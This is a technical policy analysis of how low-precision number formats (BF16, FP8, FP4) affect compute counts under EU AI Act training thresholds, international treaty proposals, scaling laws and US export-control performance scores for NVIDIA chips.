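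The guidelines accept an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is within 30% of the true figure, measured as a share of the reported number. On that measure, a provider who reported the first row's 7.5 × 10²⁴ would be 33% too low, and one who reported the second row's figure would be 33% too high. So overlooking even a moderate FP8 speedup produces an error just outside the allowed margin. With the 1.59-fold speedup that NVIDIA measured for its 4-bit format, the true figure would be 59% above a report based on the BF16 speed. Providers must document their assumptions and method, and a careful provider would include the number format, but the annex doesn't explicitly require it.

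### Why count them equally?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, recommended the rule before the Commission did. Its *Issue Brief* calls the total number of operations the "primary driver of capabilities" and recommends counting every numerical operation the same, integer or floating-point, regardless of precision, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ. The threshold is meant to predict what a model can do, so on the Forum's view the amount of work the chip does for each operation should not affect the count.

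As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in low counts, and some of its other recommendations would reduce them, such as leaving out discarded branches of a model. But equal counting gives its members' FP8 runs a higher count than they would get if an 8-bit operation had half the weight of a 16-bit one.

Erben and colleagues built on the Forum's brief and reached the same conclusion. They accept that the same hardware can perform more operations per second in narrow formats, but say that between models trained with the same number of operations, "precision differences produce only marginal capability differences". The study gives their opinion, not the Commission's position, although the JRC's expert group also contributed to the consultation on the guidelines.

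The study's annex cites no experiment for that sentence. DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's results support the claim well for 8 bits, where DeepSeek's tests came within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, and less well for 4 bits, where NVIDIA's gaps reached about 2.5%. Neither the Forum nor Erben and colleagues mention FP4 when they state the rule, and the lowest precision in their examples is FP8.

Closing a 1% or 2% gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute, so a gap that is marginal in loss may not be marginal in compute. Suppose one developer reaches a certain loss in NVFP4 with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a second uses MXFP4 and needs 36% more tokens to match it, as NVIDIA did. The second developer would declare 1.09 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the EU's duties, although its model predicts text no better than the first. Counting operations in both formats equally overstates the second model's capability.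 A flat count therefore doesn't remove the effect of precision, though the error is on the cautious side and the second developer could avoid it by choosing a better format.

The rule also has a practical reason, which the Forum's brief doesn't spell out. With equal counting, a verifier who knows the number of parameters and tokens doesn't need to know the format. If the rule weighted operations by format, the developer would have to disclose how much of the run used each format, and the verifier would have to check it. That is hard for a run like *Dory1.0-4B*, which switched format partway through. The Forum would also accept any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%, which lets developers ignore most of the extra arithmetic needed to keep a low-precision run stable.

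### Objections to equal counting

One objection is that narrow formats make the threshold cheaper to reach. Erben and colleagues count the link between compute and money as an advantage of compute thresholds, because it concentrates regulation on the companies with the most resources. Low precision weakens that link. A developer who can afford 13 days on the cluster in the example would reach the EU threshold in FP8 but stay under it in BF16, at 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

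A developer can train a more capable model in FP8 than in BF16 for the same money, so a threshold meant to track capability should cover the larger run. If too many developers exceed the threshold, the remedy is to raise it. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments such as "increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. The factor of 1.33 from the number format is small compared with that uncertainty.

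Quantising a finished model by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 lets more people run it but doesn't change its training count. Someone worried about the spread of dangerous models could therefore object that the threshold doesn't account for this wider access.

For classifying the model, though, an unchanged count is the right result. A quantised model can keep nearly all its abilities, as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super did, and it would be odd if a developer could take such a model out of regulation by rounding its weights. Any extra training that adapts the weights to the rounding adds to the total under the Commission's guidelines, because it updates the parameters. How cheaply people can run the model is a real concern, but a count of training operations does not measure that in any number format.

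Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, is a much bigger loophole, and changing the weight of an 8-bit operation would not close it. Under the Commission's annex, providers need not count the compute used to train the larger model. A provider can therefore give a small model part of the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and declare a small fraction of that figure.

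Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes a more general case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that using thresholds means overestimating how well we can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If she is right, there is little point in debating whether an FP4 operation should get slightly less than full weight, because total compute is a poor guide to risk however carefully it is counted.

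Erben and colleagues, who defend thresholds, concede that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from generated data and from computing for longer when they answer. They still consider compute the best available proxy before a model is deployed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve oversight and scrutiny. For that purpose, an error of 10% or 20% from the number format matters little, because crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look at the model. The same error would matter much more if crossing the threshold made the model illegal.

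Legislators could also rely less on operation counts. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists other ways to decide which models to regulate, including benchmark results, revenue, number of users and how people use a model. None of these depends on the number format, but most are available only once the model exists, and revenue and user numbers only once it is on sale.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

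Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set compute thresholds above which training would be illegal. The four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on verification methods and do not specify a threshold.

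| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Training regulated above (operations) | Hardware banned above (operations per second) | Hardware regulated above (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | none | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
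| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

"Regulated" means monitored in the proposal by Scher and colleagues and licensed in the other two. The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, far more than the difference any choice of format could make. DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would all have been illegal under a limit of 10²⁴, but none would have exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ on pretraining alone.

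Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison gives no number format for any of these thresholds, but it is a summary, so a proposal may still define one in its full text. For the training limits, counting every operation equally, whatever its format, would be an easy default to write into a treaty, and a given model would have the same total in any format.

Limits on hardware speed need to specify a number format. Miotti and colleagues would license hardware above 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 44 B200s reach that speed at their dense BF16 rate, 22 at their FP8 rate and 11 at their FP4 rate. An owner of 30 B200s would therefore be under the limit at the BF16 rate but over it at the FP8 and FP4 rates. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100s, which is clear for owners of H100s. For other chips, a treaty would need a rule for converting them into H100 equivalents, and the result would depend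 on which format's rates the rule compares.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two of the eight proposals include hardware controls that restrict a chip's speed and the precision it can use: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, and a report on verification mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart. If inspectors could rely on a chip to run only in certain formats, they would know which peak rate to apply to it.

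## Can compute be measured so that different formats are comparable?

No existing measure of training compute is comparable across all number formats, closely tied to capability and easy for an outsider to check. Counting every operation equally comes closest to meeting these criteria for training in 16 and 8 bits. For 4-bit training, it probably overstates what a run achieves, though by how much is uncertain. At the scale of the EU threshold, estimates from published scaling laws range from about 8% to 60% for the value of a 4-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one.

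In a hypothetical comparison, training run A uses 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16, run B uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ in FP8 and run C uses 2.0 × 10²⁵ in FP4. Counting every operation equally, as the European Commission's guidelines do, ranks C first and A last. Weighting each operation by the number of bits in its format reverses the order. Training thresholds are meant to identify capable models, so the ranking should match how capable the three models turn out to be.

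### Weighting operations by their bits

Bit weighting multiplies the number of operations by the bit width of their format. In 16-bit equivalents, run A still has 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, but B has 0.75 × 10²⁵ and C has 0.5 × 10²⁵. US export controls weight a chip's speed in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) also measure a training run's compute this way, though they acknowledge that halving the bits usually increases speed by less than a factor of two.

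This measure is appealing because it tracks chip time. An H100's peak dense operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, comes to about 15,800 trillion in both BF16 and FP8, so a verifier could estimate the bit-weighted total from chip-hours without knowing the format.

In real training, bit-weighted compute tracks chip time less closely, because utilisation falls in narrow formats. NVIDIA measured training throughput per chip equivalent to 18,640 trillion bit-weighted operations per second in BF16, but only 7,400 trillion in NVFP4. Using the BF16 rate to estimate the 4-bit run's bit-weighted total from chip time would therefore overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

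Researchers who compress networks to fit on small chips use a steeper weighting, called bit operations. As *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) explains, the cost of multiplying two numbers grows with the product of their bit widths, and the cost of adding the result to a running total grows with the width of that total. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, *Ps and Qs* (2021) gives this formula, here without its adjustment for deleted weights:

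bit operations = m × n × (bₐ × b_w + bₐ + b_w + log₂ n)

Here bₐ and b_w are the bit widths of the activations and the weights. If the layer has 16,384 inputs, each multiply-add takes 302 bit operations in a 16-bit format, 94 in an 8-bit format and 38 in a 4-bit format. On this measure, run C did about a quarter as much work as run A, rather than half as much.

*QONNX* (2022) lists a small digit-recognition network that needs 59,008 bit operations with 1-bit weights and activations, and 236,032 with 2-bit ones. The 2-bit version is more accurate, at 96.60% compared with 93.17%. Counting every multiply-add equally, regardless of number format, would give both versions the same total of 59,008.

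Bit operations are a measure of hardware. According to *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023), they accurately predict the chip area an accelerator needs and, from that, its power use. But *Hardware-Aware Design of a GNN-Based Hit Filtering Algorithm for the Belle II* (2026), which applies the metric to a filter for particle-detector data, calls it a rough estimate that can't guarantee a design will fit on a particular chip. The formula also treats FP16 and BF16 alike because both have 16 bits, although an FP16 multiplier has to form 121 single-bit products and a BF16 multiplier only 64.

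Hardware cost is the wrong basis for a training threshold. If all of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining counted as 4-bit, bit weighting would cut its total from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²⁴, even though its loss stayed close to that of NVIDIA's BF16 comparison branches. Bit weighting would also reward developers for choosing a narrower format. A developer with an FP8 run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations could declare 0.95 × 10²⁵ and stay below the EU threshold.

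### Low precision as a smaller model

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the standard form is:

loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and however long the training. The other letters are fitted constants.

To find out how bit width enters this formula, Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, in precisions from 3 to 16 bits. When they held the data fixed, a small model with many bits could reach the same loss as a larger model with fewer. Bits and parameters were therefore interchangeable up to a point, and a loss of precision P could be written as a smaller effective number of parameters, Nₑ:

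Nₑ = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracketed term is close to 1 when P is large and falls steeply when P is small. It is cubed because the weights, the activations and the stored values used in attention each reduce the effective size. The short formula uses an average γ for all three. With the separate constants Kumar and colleagues fitted, Nₑ is about 99% of N at 16 bits, 83% at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits.

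This also gives a way to convert compute. A low-precision model with N parameters reaches the same loss as a full-precision model with Nₑ parameters trained on the same data. Its 6 × N × D operations therefore count as 6 × Nₑ × D, which means each operation is weighted by Nₑ/N. The conversion is exact under the formula if every developer picks the best balance of model size and data for its format. Run A then counts as 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations, B as 1.24 × 10²⁵ and C as 0.38 × 10²⁵, so B is the largest, followed by A and then C.

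If cost grows in proportion to bits, the best format for a developer is the one with the highest weight per bit. This ratio is 0.062 at 16 bits, 0.103 at 8 bits and 0.048 at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, regardless of budget. If the developer has already fixed the model's size, though, the best precision rises slowly as the budget grows.

The 4-bit figure is the least reliable. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to integer formats. In their larger tests with floating-point formats, the predictions matched well until 4 bits, where results for the two kinds of format diverged. A floating-point format usually loses less, so 0.38 × 10²⁵ may be too low for run C. However, they rounded numbers only in the forward pass, the prediction step, which biases the figure upward because real low-precision training also rounds in the backward pass, which calculates the corrections.

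Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and datasets. The largest model they tested had 1.7 billion parameters. Training it on 26 billion tokens, the most data they used, would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/30,000 of the operations in run A.

### Newer laws for 4-bit training

Later methods make much better use of 4 bits. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do every multiplication in a model's linear layers in MXFP4. Its scaling law, fitted to models with 30 million to 200 million parameters, discounts parameters for rounding in the forward pass and training tokens for rounding in the backward pass. With Quartet, parameters count at 64% and tokens at 94%, so an FP4 operation is worth about 0.60 of a full-precision one. The paper treats FP8 as lossless. Under this law, run C is worth 1.2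 × 10²⁵ operations, more than A but less than B.

The discount depends on the training method as well as the number of bits. The best earlier 4-bit method in Castro and colleagues' comparison, which used an integer format, was only as effective as full-precision training with 50% of the parameters and 15% of the tokens. Each operation in that method is therefore worth 0.075 of a full-precision operation, an eighth as much as in Quartet. A verifier who knew only that a run used 4 bits would not know which weight to apply.

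The best trade-off has also shifted, to around 4 bits with *QuEST* (2025), a method that Castro and colleagues built on for the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) fits separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the scaling factors that numbers share, so its predictions can differ between formats with the same total width.

The newest scaling law is less favourable to 4-bit formats at large scale. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) still lowers the effective number of parameters and tokens, but it adds an error that doesn't shrink with a larger model or longer training.

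They illustrate the cause with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which the format must round to 0 or 1. The best available value is 0. At 0, training pushes the stored, unrounded weight up until it rounds to 1. At 1, training pushes it down three times as hard until it rounds to 0 again, and the cycle repeats. The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, and more training never stops the oscillation.

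Kim and colleagues did 375 runs with models of 280 million to 910 million parameters. They fitted the law to at most 315 of these, with models of up to 640 million parameters, and tested it on larger models or longer runs. Its mean squared error was up to 4.4 times smaller than that of Castro and colleagues' law in these tests, and up to 11 times smaller when they repeated the exercise with Castro and colleagues' published runs. Removing the law's term for permanent error from the forward pass roughly tripled the prediction error, which is good evidence for that term at small scale. Together, the permanent errors add about 0.0025 to the loss for MXFP8 and 0.023 for NVFP4 with the best recipe they tested.

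As a run grows, the other sources of error shrink and the permanent error matters more, so the best precision rises with the budget. If MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 is 3 times as fast, the law favours MXFP8 in the forward pass from a budget of about 10²⁰ operations, and in both passes from about 5 × 10²². NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, with a budget dozens of times larger than that. Either NVIDIA could have trained a better model for the same money in 8 bits, or the law overstates the permanent error at that size.

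*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified learning problem with stochastic rounding and finds that low precision need not cause a permanent error if the model's width and training time grow with the budget. Theory hasn't settled the matter, though, and nobody has published the direct test, which would compare matched full-length BF16 and 4-bit runs near 10²⁵ operations.

### Where the laws put the three runs

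The table gives each run's size in units of 10²⁵ BF16-equivalent operations. The last three rows are extrapolations from small models. The last row assumes that run B uses MXFP8 and run C uses the best NVFP4 recipe.

| Measure | A (BF16) | B (FP8) | C (FP4) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | C, B, A |
| Bit weighting | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | A, B, C |
| Bit operations | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.25 | A, B, C |
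| Kumar and colleagues | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.38 | B, A, C |
| Castro and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | B, C, A |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.16 | B, A, C |

B ranks first under all three scaling laws, but not under equal counting or bit weighting. Under Kim and colleagues' law, though, A and B are effectively tied, because their predicted losses differ by about 0.0005 and the law's typical error is about 0.002 even on small models.

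Run C ranks above run A only if an FP4 operation is worth more than half a BF16 operation, and above run B only if it is worth more than three-quarters of an FP8 operation. At this scale, only Castro and colleagues' law puts the value above half a BF16 operation, and none of the three laws puts it above three-quarters of an FP8 operation.

The extreme figure at the bottom right comes from a small difference in loss. Kim and colleagues' law predicts a loss of about 2.579 for A and 2.597 for C, a gap of 0.7%. It also predicts that both runs are close to the lowest loss any model could reach, where removing the last few thousandths takes an enormous amount of compute. A BF16 run could therefore match C's loss with less than a sixth of A's operations.

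The weight of a 4-bit operation also changes with the size of the run. Under Kim and colleagues' law, an NVFP4 operation is worth 0.78 of a BF16 operation in a run of about 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range they fitted, and 0.08 in run C. If they are right about the permanent error, no single exchange rate between formats can work for runs of all sizes.

### Does precision make only a marginal difference?

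Erben and colleagues claimed that precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of operations. At 8 bits, the evidence supports this. At the scale of run B, the three laws give an FP8 operation between 0.7 and 1.0 times the weight of a BF16 operation. In Castro and colleagues' law, the 1.0 is an assumption. Even the lowest figure implies an error about as large as the Commission already accepts in compute estimates. DeepSeek's direct tests of FP8 also support the claim.

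At 4 bits, the size of the difference depends on whether it is measured in test scores, loss or compute. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) compared FP4 and BF16 models with 1.3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The FP4 models' average accuracy on downstream tasks was similar to the BF16 models' and sometimes slightly higher, though average scores can hide small losses of quality. In Kim and colleagues' tests on a 430-million-parameter model, fully NVFP4 recipes raised the loss by between 1.07% and 1.69%. The three-run comparison shows that a gap of this kind can be equivalent to a several-fold difference in compute.

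The claim has little support below 4 bits. Many of Kumar and colleagues' runs diverged when activations or attention values had only 3 bits. *QuEST* achieved stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but 4 bits still gave a better trade-off. No NVIDIA chip from the A100 to the B300 has a faster floating-point mode narrower than 4 bits, so this range matters little for large declared runs today.

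Bit width can also mislead when a run mixes formats. The backward pass accounts for two-thirds of training operations, so a run with FP4 in the forward pass and FP8 in the backward pass averages 6.7 bits per operation, while the reverse arrangement averages 5.3. The constants in Kim and colleagues' law give the run with the FP4 forward pass a permanent error of about 0.016 and the reverse arrangement about 0.010, because rounding in the forward pass does more harm. Weighting operations by bit width would therefore give a lower score to the run that the law predicts will perform better.

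### Effective compute in developers' safety policies

AI developers use "effective compute" in a broader sense, which covers better algorithms as well as number formats. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out when the company will test and restrict its models, defined the term as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in FP8, and its methods from two years earlier would have needed 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the same capability, the model's effective compute is 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This figure already includes any harm from rounding, because it is based on the finished model's capability.

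Effective compute is more useful than a raw count for a developer deciding when to repeat its safety tests, because a raw count would miss the threefold gain from better methods. Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute as one possible response to improving algorithms in legal thresholds, alongside adjusting the threshold over time.

An outsider can hardly verify such a figure. The developer has to choose a baseline set of old methods and a test of capability, plot how models trained with the old methods improve on that test as compute grows, and find the point on the line that matches the new model. The baseline models and their training records are usually private. To check the example directly, an outsider would have to train a model with the old methods using 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as the declared run used.

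Measured effective compute can also depend on the choice of test. A method that mainly improves mathematics might triple effective compute on a mathematics test but barely change it on a test of factual knowledge. If the old and new methods improve at different rates as compute grows, the effective-compute ratio between them also depends on the scale at which the developer compares them, as it does for NVFP4 under Kim and colleagues' law.

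Post-training makes the comparison even harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some training techniques add more capability than others for the same compute, and that reasoning training is the most important example. Effective compute is meant to capture this difference, but a developer whose baseline models had no reasoning training has no obvious trend to compare against.

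### Which measure to declare

Equal counting is the best of these measures for a legal threshold. A verifier can estimate the count from parameters and tokens without knowing the format, and a new format doesn't require a new rule. The count fits capability well at 8 bits. At 4 bits it tends to include too many models, since every scaling law gives a low-precision operation a weight of 1 or less. This error is tolerable if crossing the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny.

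Bit weighting is harder to check because the verifier needs to know how many operations ran in each format. New formats also make it unclear which bit width to count. NVFP4 takes up about 4.5 bits per value once its scaling factors are included, and DeepSeek-V4 rounded its weights to 4 bits but multiplied them in 8. Bit weighting is a better measure of how much chip capacity a run used than of the resulting model.

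A weight derived from a scaling law targets capability most directly, but regulators couldn't yet write one into a rule. Constants published within a span of less than two years imply weights of 0.19, 0.60 and 0.08 for a 4-bit operation at this scale. The right weight also depends on training details that developers may not want to disclose.

Developers could avoid committing to any of these weights by declaring operations separately for each format, for example 1.2 × 10²⁵ in FP8 and 0.1 × 10²⁵ in BF16. The unweighted sum would determine whether the run is over the threshold. If better evidence on 4-bit training appears, a regulator could reweight old declarations without asking developers to measure their runs again.

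## How do export controls and compute inventories rate a chip with several formats?

US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of its number format and use whichever format gives the highest result. For most AI chips, the format barely changes this score, because halving the bits doubles the speed. NVIDIA's B300 is an exception because its 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, which raises its score by half. The same increase would put the B30A, a half-sized version proposed for China, above the ceiling under which US officials consider such sales. Inventories that add up many chips have no common rule for choosing a format, and the declared speed of the same stock of chips can vary more than fourfold depending on the format used.

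### How the US score works

The score is called Total Processing Performance (TPP). Its definition is in entry 3A090 of the US control list, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

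MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the datasheet's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the format's bit length. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 in BF16 and 624 × 8 = 4,992 in INT8.

The technical notes to the entry settle most of the questions that a chip with several formats raises:

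- The rate is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's own publications. Utilisation plays no part.
- If a chip can multiply both sparse and dense grids, the dense rate counts.
- The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication.
- If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest score counts.

Under the third of these rules, the width of the running total doesn't matter, so an FP8 multiplication with an FP32 total counts as 8-bit. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation also counts as 8-bit. DeepSeek reported that current hardware does this mixed multiplication no faster than a pure 8-bit one, so it doesn't raise the score. A future chip that did it at the full 4-bit rate would score twice as high for the mixed multiplication as for a pure 4-bit one.

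The table applies the formula to the dense peak rates of four NVIDIA chips.

| Format | Bits | A100 | H100 | B200 (HGX) | B300 (HGX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 624 | 2,144 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| TF32 | 32 | 4,992 | 15,840 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| FP16 / BF16 | 16 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| FP8 | 8 | none | 15,832 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| INT8 | 8 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 36,000 | about 1,520 |
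| FP4 | 4 | none | none | 36,000 | 54,000 |

TF32 could be counted as a 32-bit or a 19-bit format, because the chip reads 32 bits but multiplies only 19 of them. At 19 bits, the A100 would score 2,964 in this format. At 32 bits, it would only match its BF16 score, apart from rounding, so the choice has no practical effect here.

A second ambiguity could matter slightly more. The formula adds up the scores of all "processing units" on the chip, and one could argue that these include the A100's ordinary FP32 cores as well as its Tensor Cores. Counting both would raise the A100's score by an eighth, to 5,616. Published scores usually leave the ordinary cores out. For example, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists the A100 at about 5,000 and the H100 at about 15,800.

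The B300 column shows why a chip must be rated by its highest score. If exporters could choose the format, they could rate the B300 in INT8 at about 1,520, which is below every limit in the entry, even though its official score is more than three times that of an H100.

### The limits and performance density

Entry 3A090 can cover a chip because of its total processing performance (TPP) or its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with non-planar transistors, which advanced manufacturing processes use, count toward that area. The density test is meant to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers instead of one big chip.

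| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Category 3A090.a has the tighter rules. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b may qualify for a licence exception that requires the exporter to notify BIS. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside 3A090 unless they score 4,800 or more.

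NVIDIA designed the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to fit under these limits. Its FP8 rate of 296 trillion operations per second gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. At that score, it stays outside both categories if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. Adamson and colleagues note that BIS later told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 needed an export licence anyway.

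A fast 4-bit mode alone can move a chip across these thresholds. Suppose a data-centre chip scores 2,200 in every format and has a 750-square-millimetre die. Its density is 2.9, so it is uncontrolled. If the next version has 4-bit units three times as fast as its 8-bit units, as in the B300, its score rises to 3,300 and its density to 4.4. The new version falls under 3A090.b, although it trains models in BF16 or FP8 no faster than the old one.

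Whether that outcome is right depends on how much buyers use 4-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published Adamson and colleagues' report, is a US think tank that favours tight controls. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that TPP can mislead when used to compare chip generations, because it treats FP4 and FP8 rates as directly comparable. IFP's industry contacts said that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) for training, so IFP preferred to compare chips at their FP8 rates.

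NVIDIA has now pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, so the 4-bit rate can no longer be dismissed as a marketing figure, though that was a fair reading in December 2025. The measured gains from 4-bit training are still much smaller than the peak rates suggest. A B300's score of 54,000 also overstates its advantage over a B200 for any developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, because the two chips have the same peak rate in those formats.

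### The B30A and the figure of "more than 18 times"

In 2025, press reports described the B30A, a chip NVIDIA was developing for China. It would have one processor die and four stacks of memory, compared with two dies and eight stacks in a B300, and so about half the performance. President Trump said in August that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% taken off, but by December, according to IFP, the administration had decided not to export one.

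Adamson and colleagues wrote that the B30A would exceed US control thresholds by "more than 18 times". In a footnote, they divide the chip's 30,000 TPP by a limit of 1,600, which gives 18.75. They use the 1,600 limit because the chip's density is above 5.92. The density would also be above 5.92 at the FP8 score of 18,000 TPP, since the die would have to be larger than 3,000 square millimetres to bring it below that figure.

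The 30,000 score must come from the FP4 rate. If half a B300 scores 30,000, a whole one scores 60,000, which corresponds to 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits or 7,500 trillion at 8 bits. IFP lists 15,000 trillion in FP4 and 5,000 trillion in FP8 for the B300 in NVIDIA's 72-chip GB300 system, so only the 4-bit figure matches. The calculation also depends on the version of the B300, because the one for eight-chip HGX boards is about a tenth slower.

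| Basis for the B30A (half a B300) | TPP | Multiple of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, GB300 version | 30,000 | 18.75 |
| FP4, HGX version | 27,000 | 16.9 |
| FP8, GB300 version | 20,000 | 12.5 |
| FP8, HGX version | 18,000 | 11.25 |

Using FP4 follows the official rule, which counts a chip's highest score. The figure of 18 is therefore right as a legal comparison if one takes the faster version, but it overstates how much more training a buyer could do. The choice of FP4 also affects the claim that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. In FP8, which both chips support, the B30A would be about eight times as fast.

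### Does the format decide whether China could buy it?

The B30A is far over the 2023 export thresholds whether it is rated in FP4 or FP8. The choice of format does matter for a higher ceiling set by the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved some chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

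The table compares four chips against this ceiling. The bandwidths and the upper ends of the ranges are figures from IFP's two reports or half of those figures.

| Chip | TPP in FP8 | Highest TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| Half a B200 (hypothetical) | 18,000 to 20,000 | 18,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 | yes |
| B30A | 18,000 to 20,000 | 27,000 to 30,000 | 4,000 | no |
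| B300 | 36,000 to 40,000 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 8,000 | no |

The B30A would fail at its FP4 score, although it would pass at its FP8 score. The FP4 score counts because the rule uses the definition of TPP in entry 3A090. Half a B200 would pass in every format, because the B200's 4-bit rate is only twice its 8-bit rate.

NVIDIA could therefore get a B30A under 21,000 by slowing down only its 4-bit arithmetic. If FP4 ran at twice the FP8 rate instead of three times, the chip's legal score would fall by a third, to between 18,000 and 20,000. Training in BF16 and FP8, the formats most developers are likely to use, would be just as fast as before.

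A chip must also meet conditions besides the performance test. The policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. It also caps exports of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China has no US shipments, so its cap would be zero. Both conditions would exclude a slowed-down B30A as well as the hypothetical half B200. A chip that passes every test still gets only a case-by-case review, which can end in refusal.

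Unlike TPP, the memory limit doesn't depend on number format. A bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is the same whether the bytes hold 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. This makes it a useful second test of how well a chip runs models, which usually depends more on how fast the chip can fetch weights than on how fast it can multiply them. IFP points out that an H200, which has no 4-bit arithmetic units, can store a model's weights in FP4 and multiply them in FP8. Reading the weights then takes half as much bandwidth as in FP8, so the H200 gets much of the benefit of FP4 with no increase in its TPP.

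### Checking a chip's declared score

The January 2026 rule is unusual in requiring an outside party to check the score. The exporter must declare the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed to other chips, and power consumption at maximum TPP. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent testing lab must confirm the declared specifications. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. According to BIS, the lab may test a representative sample that it picks from the batch.

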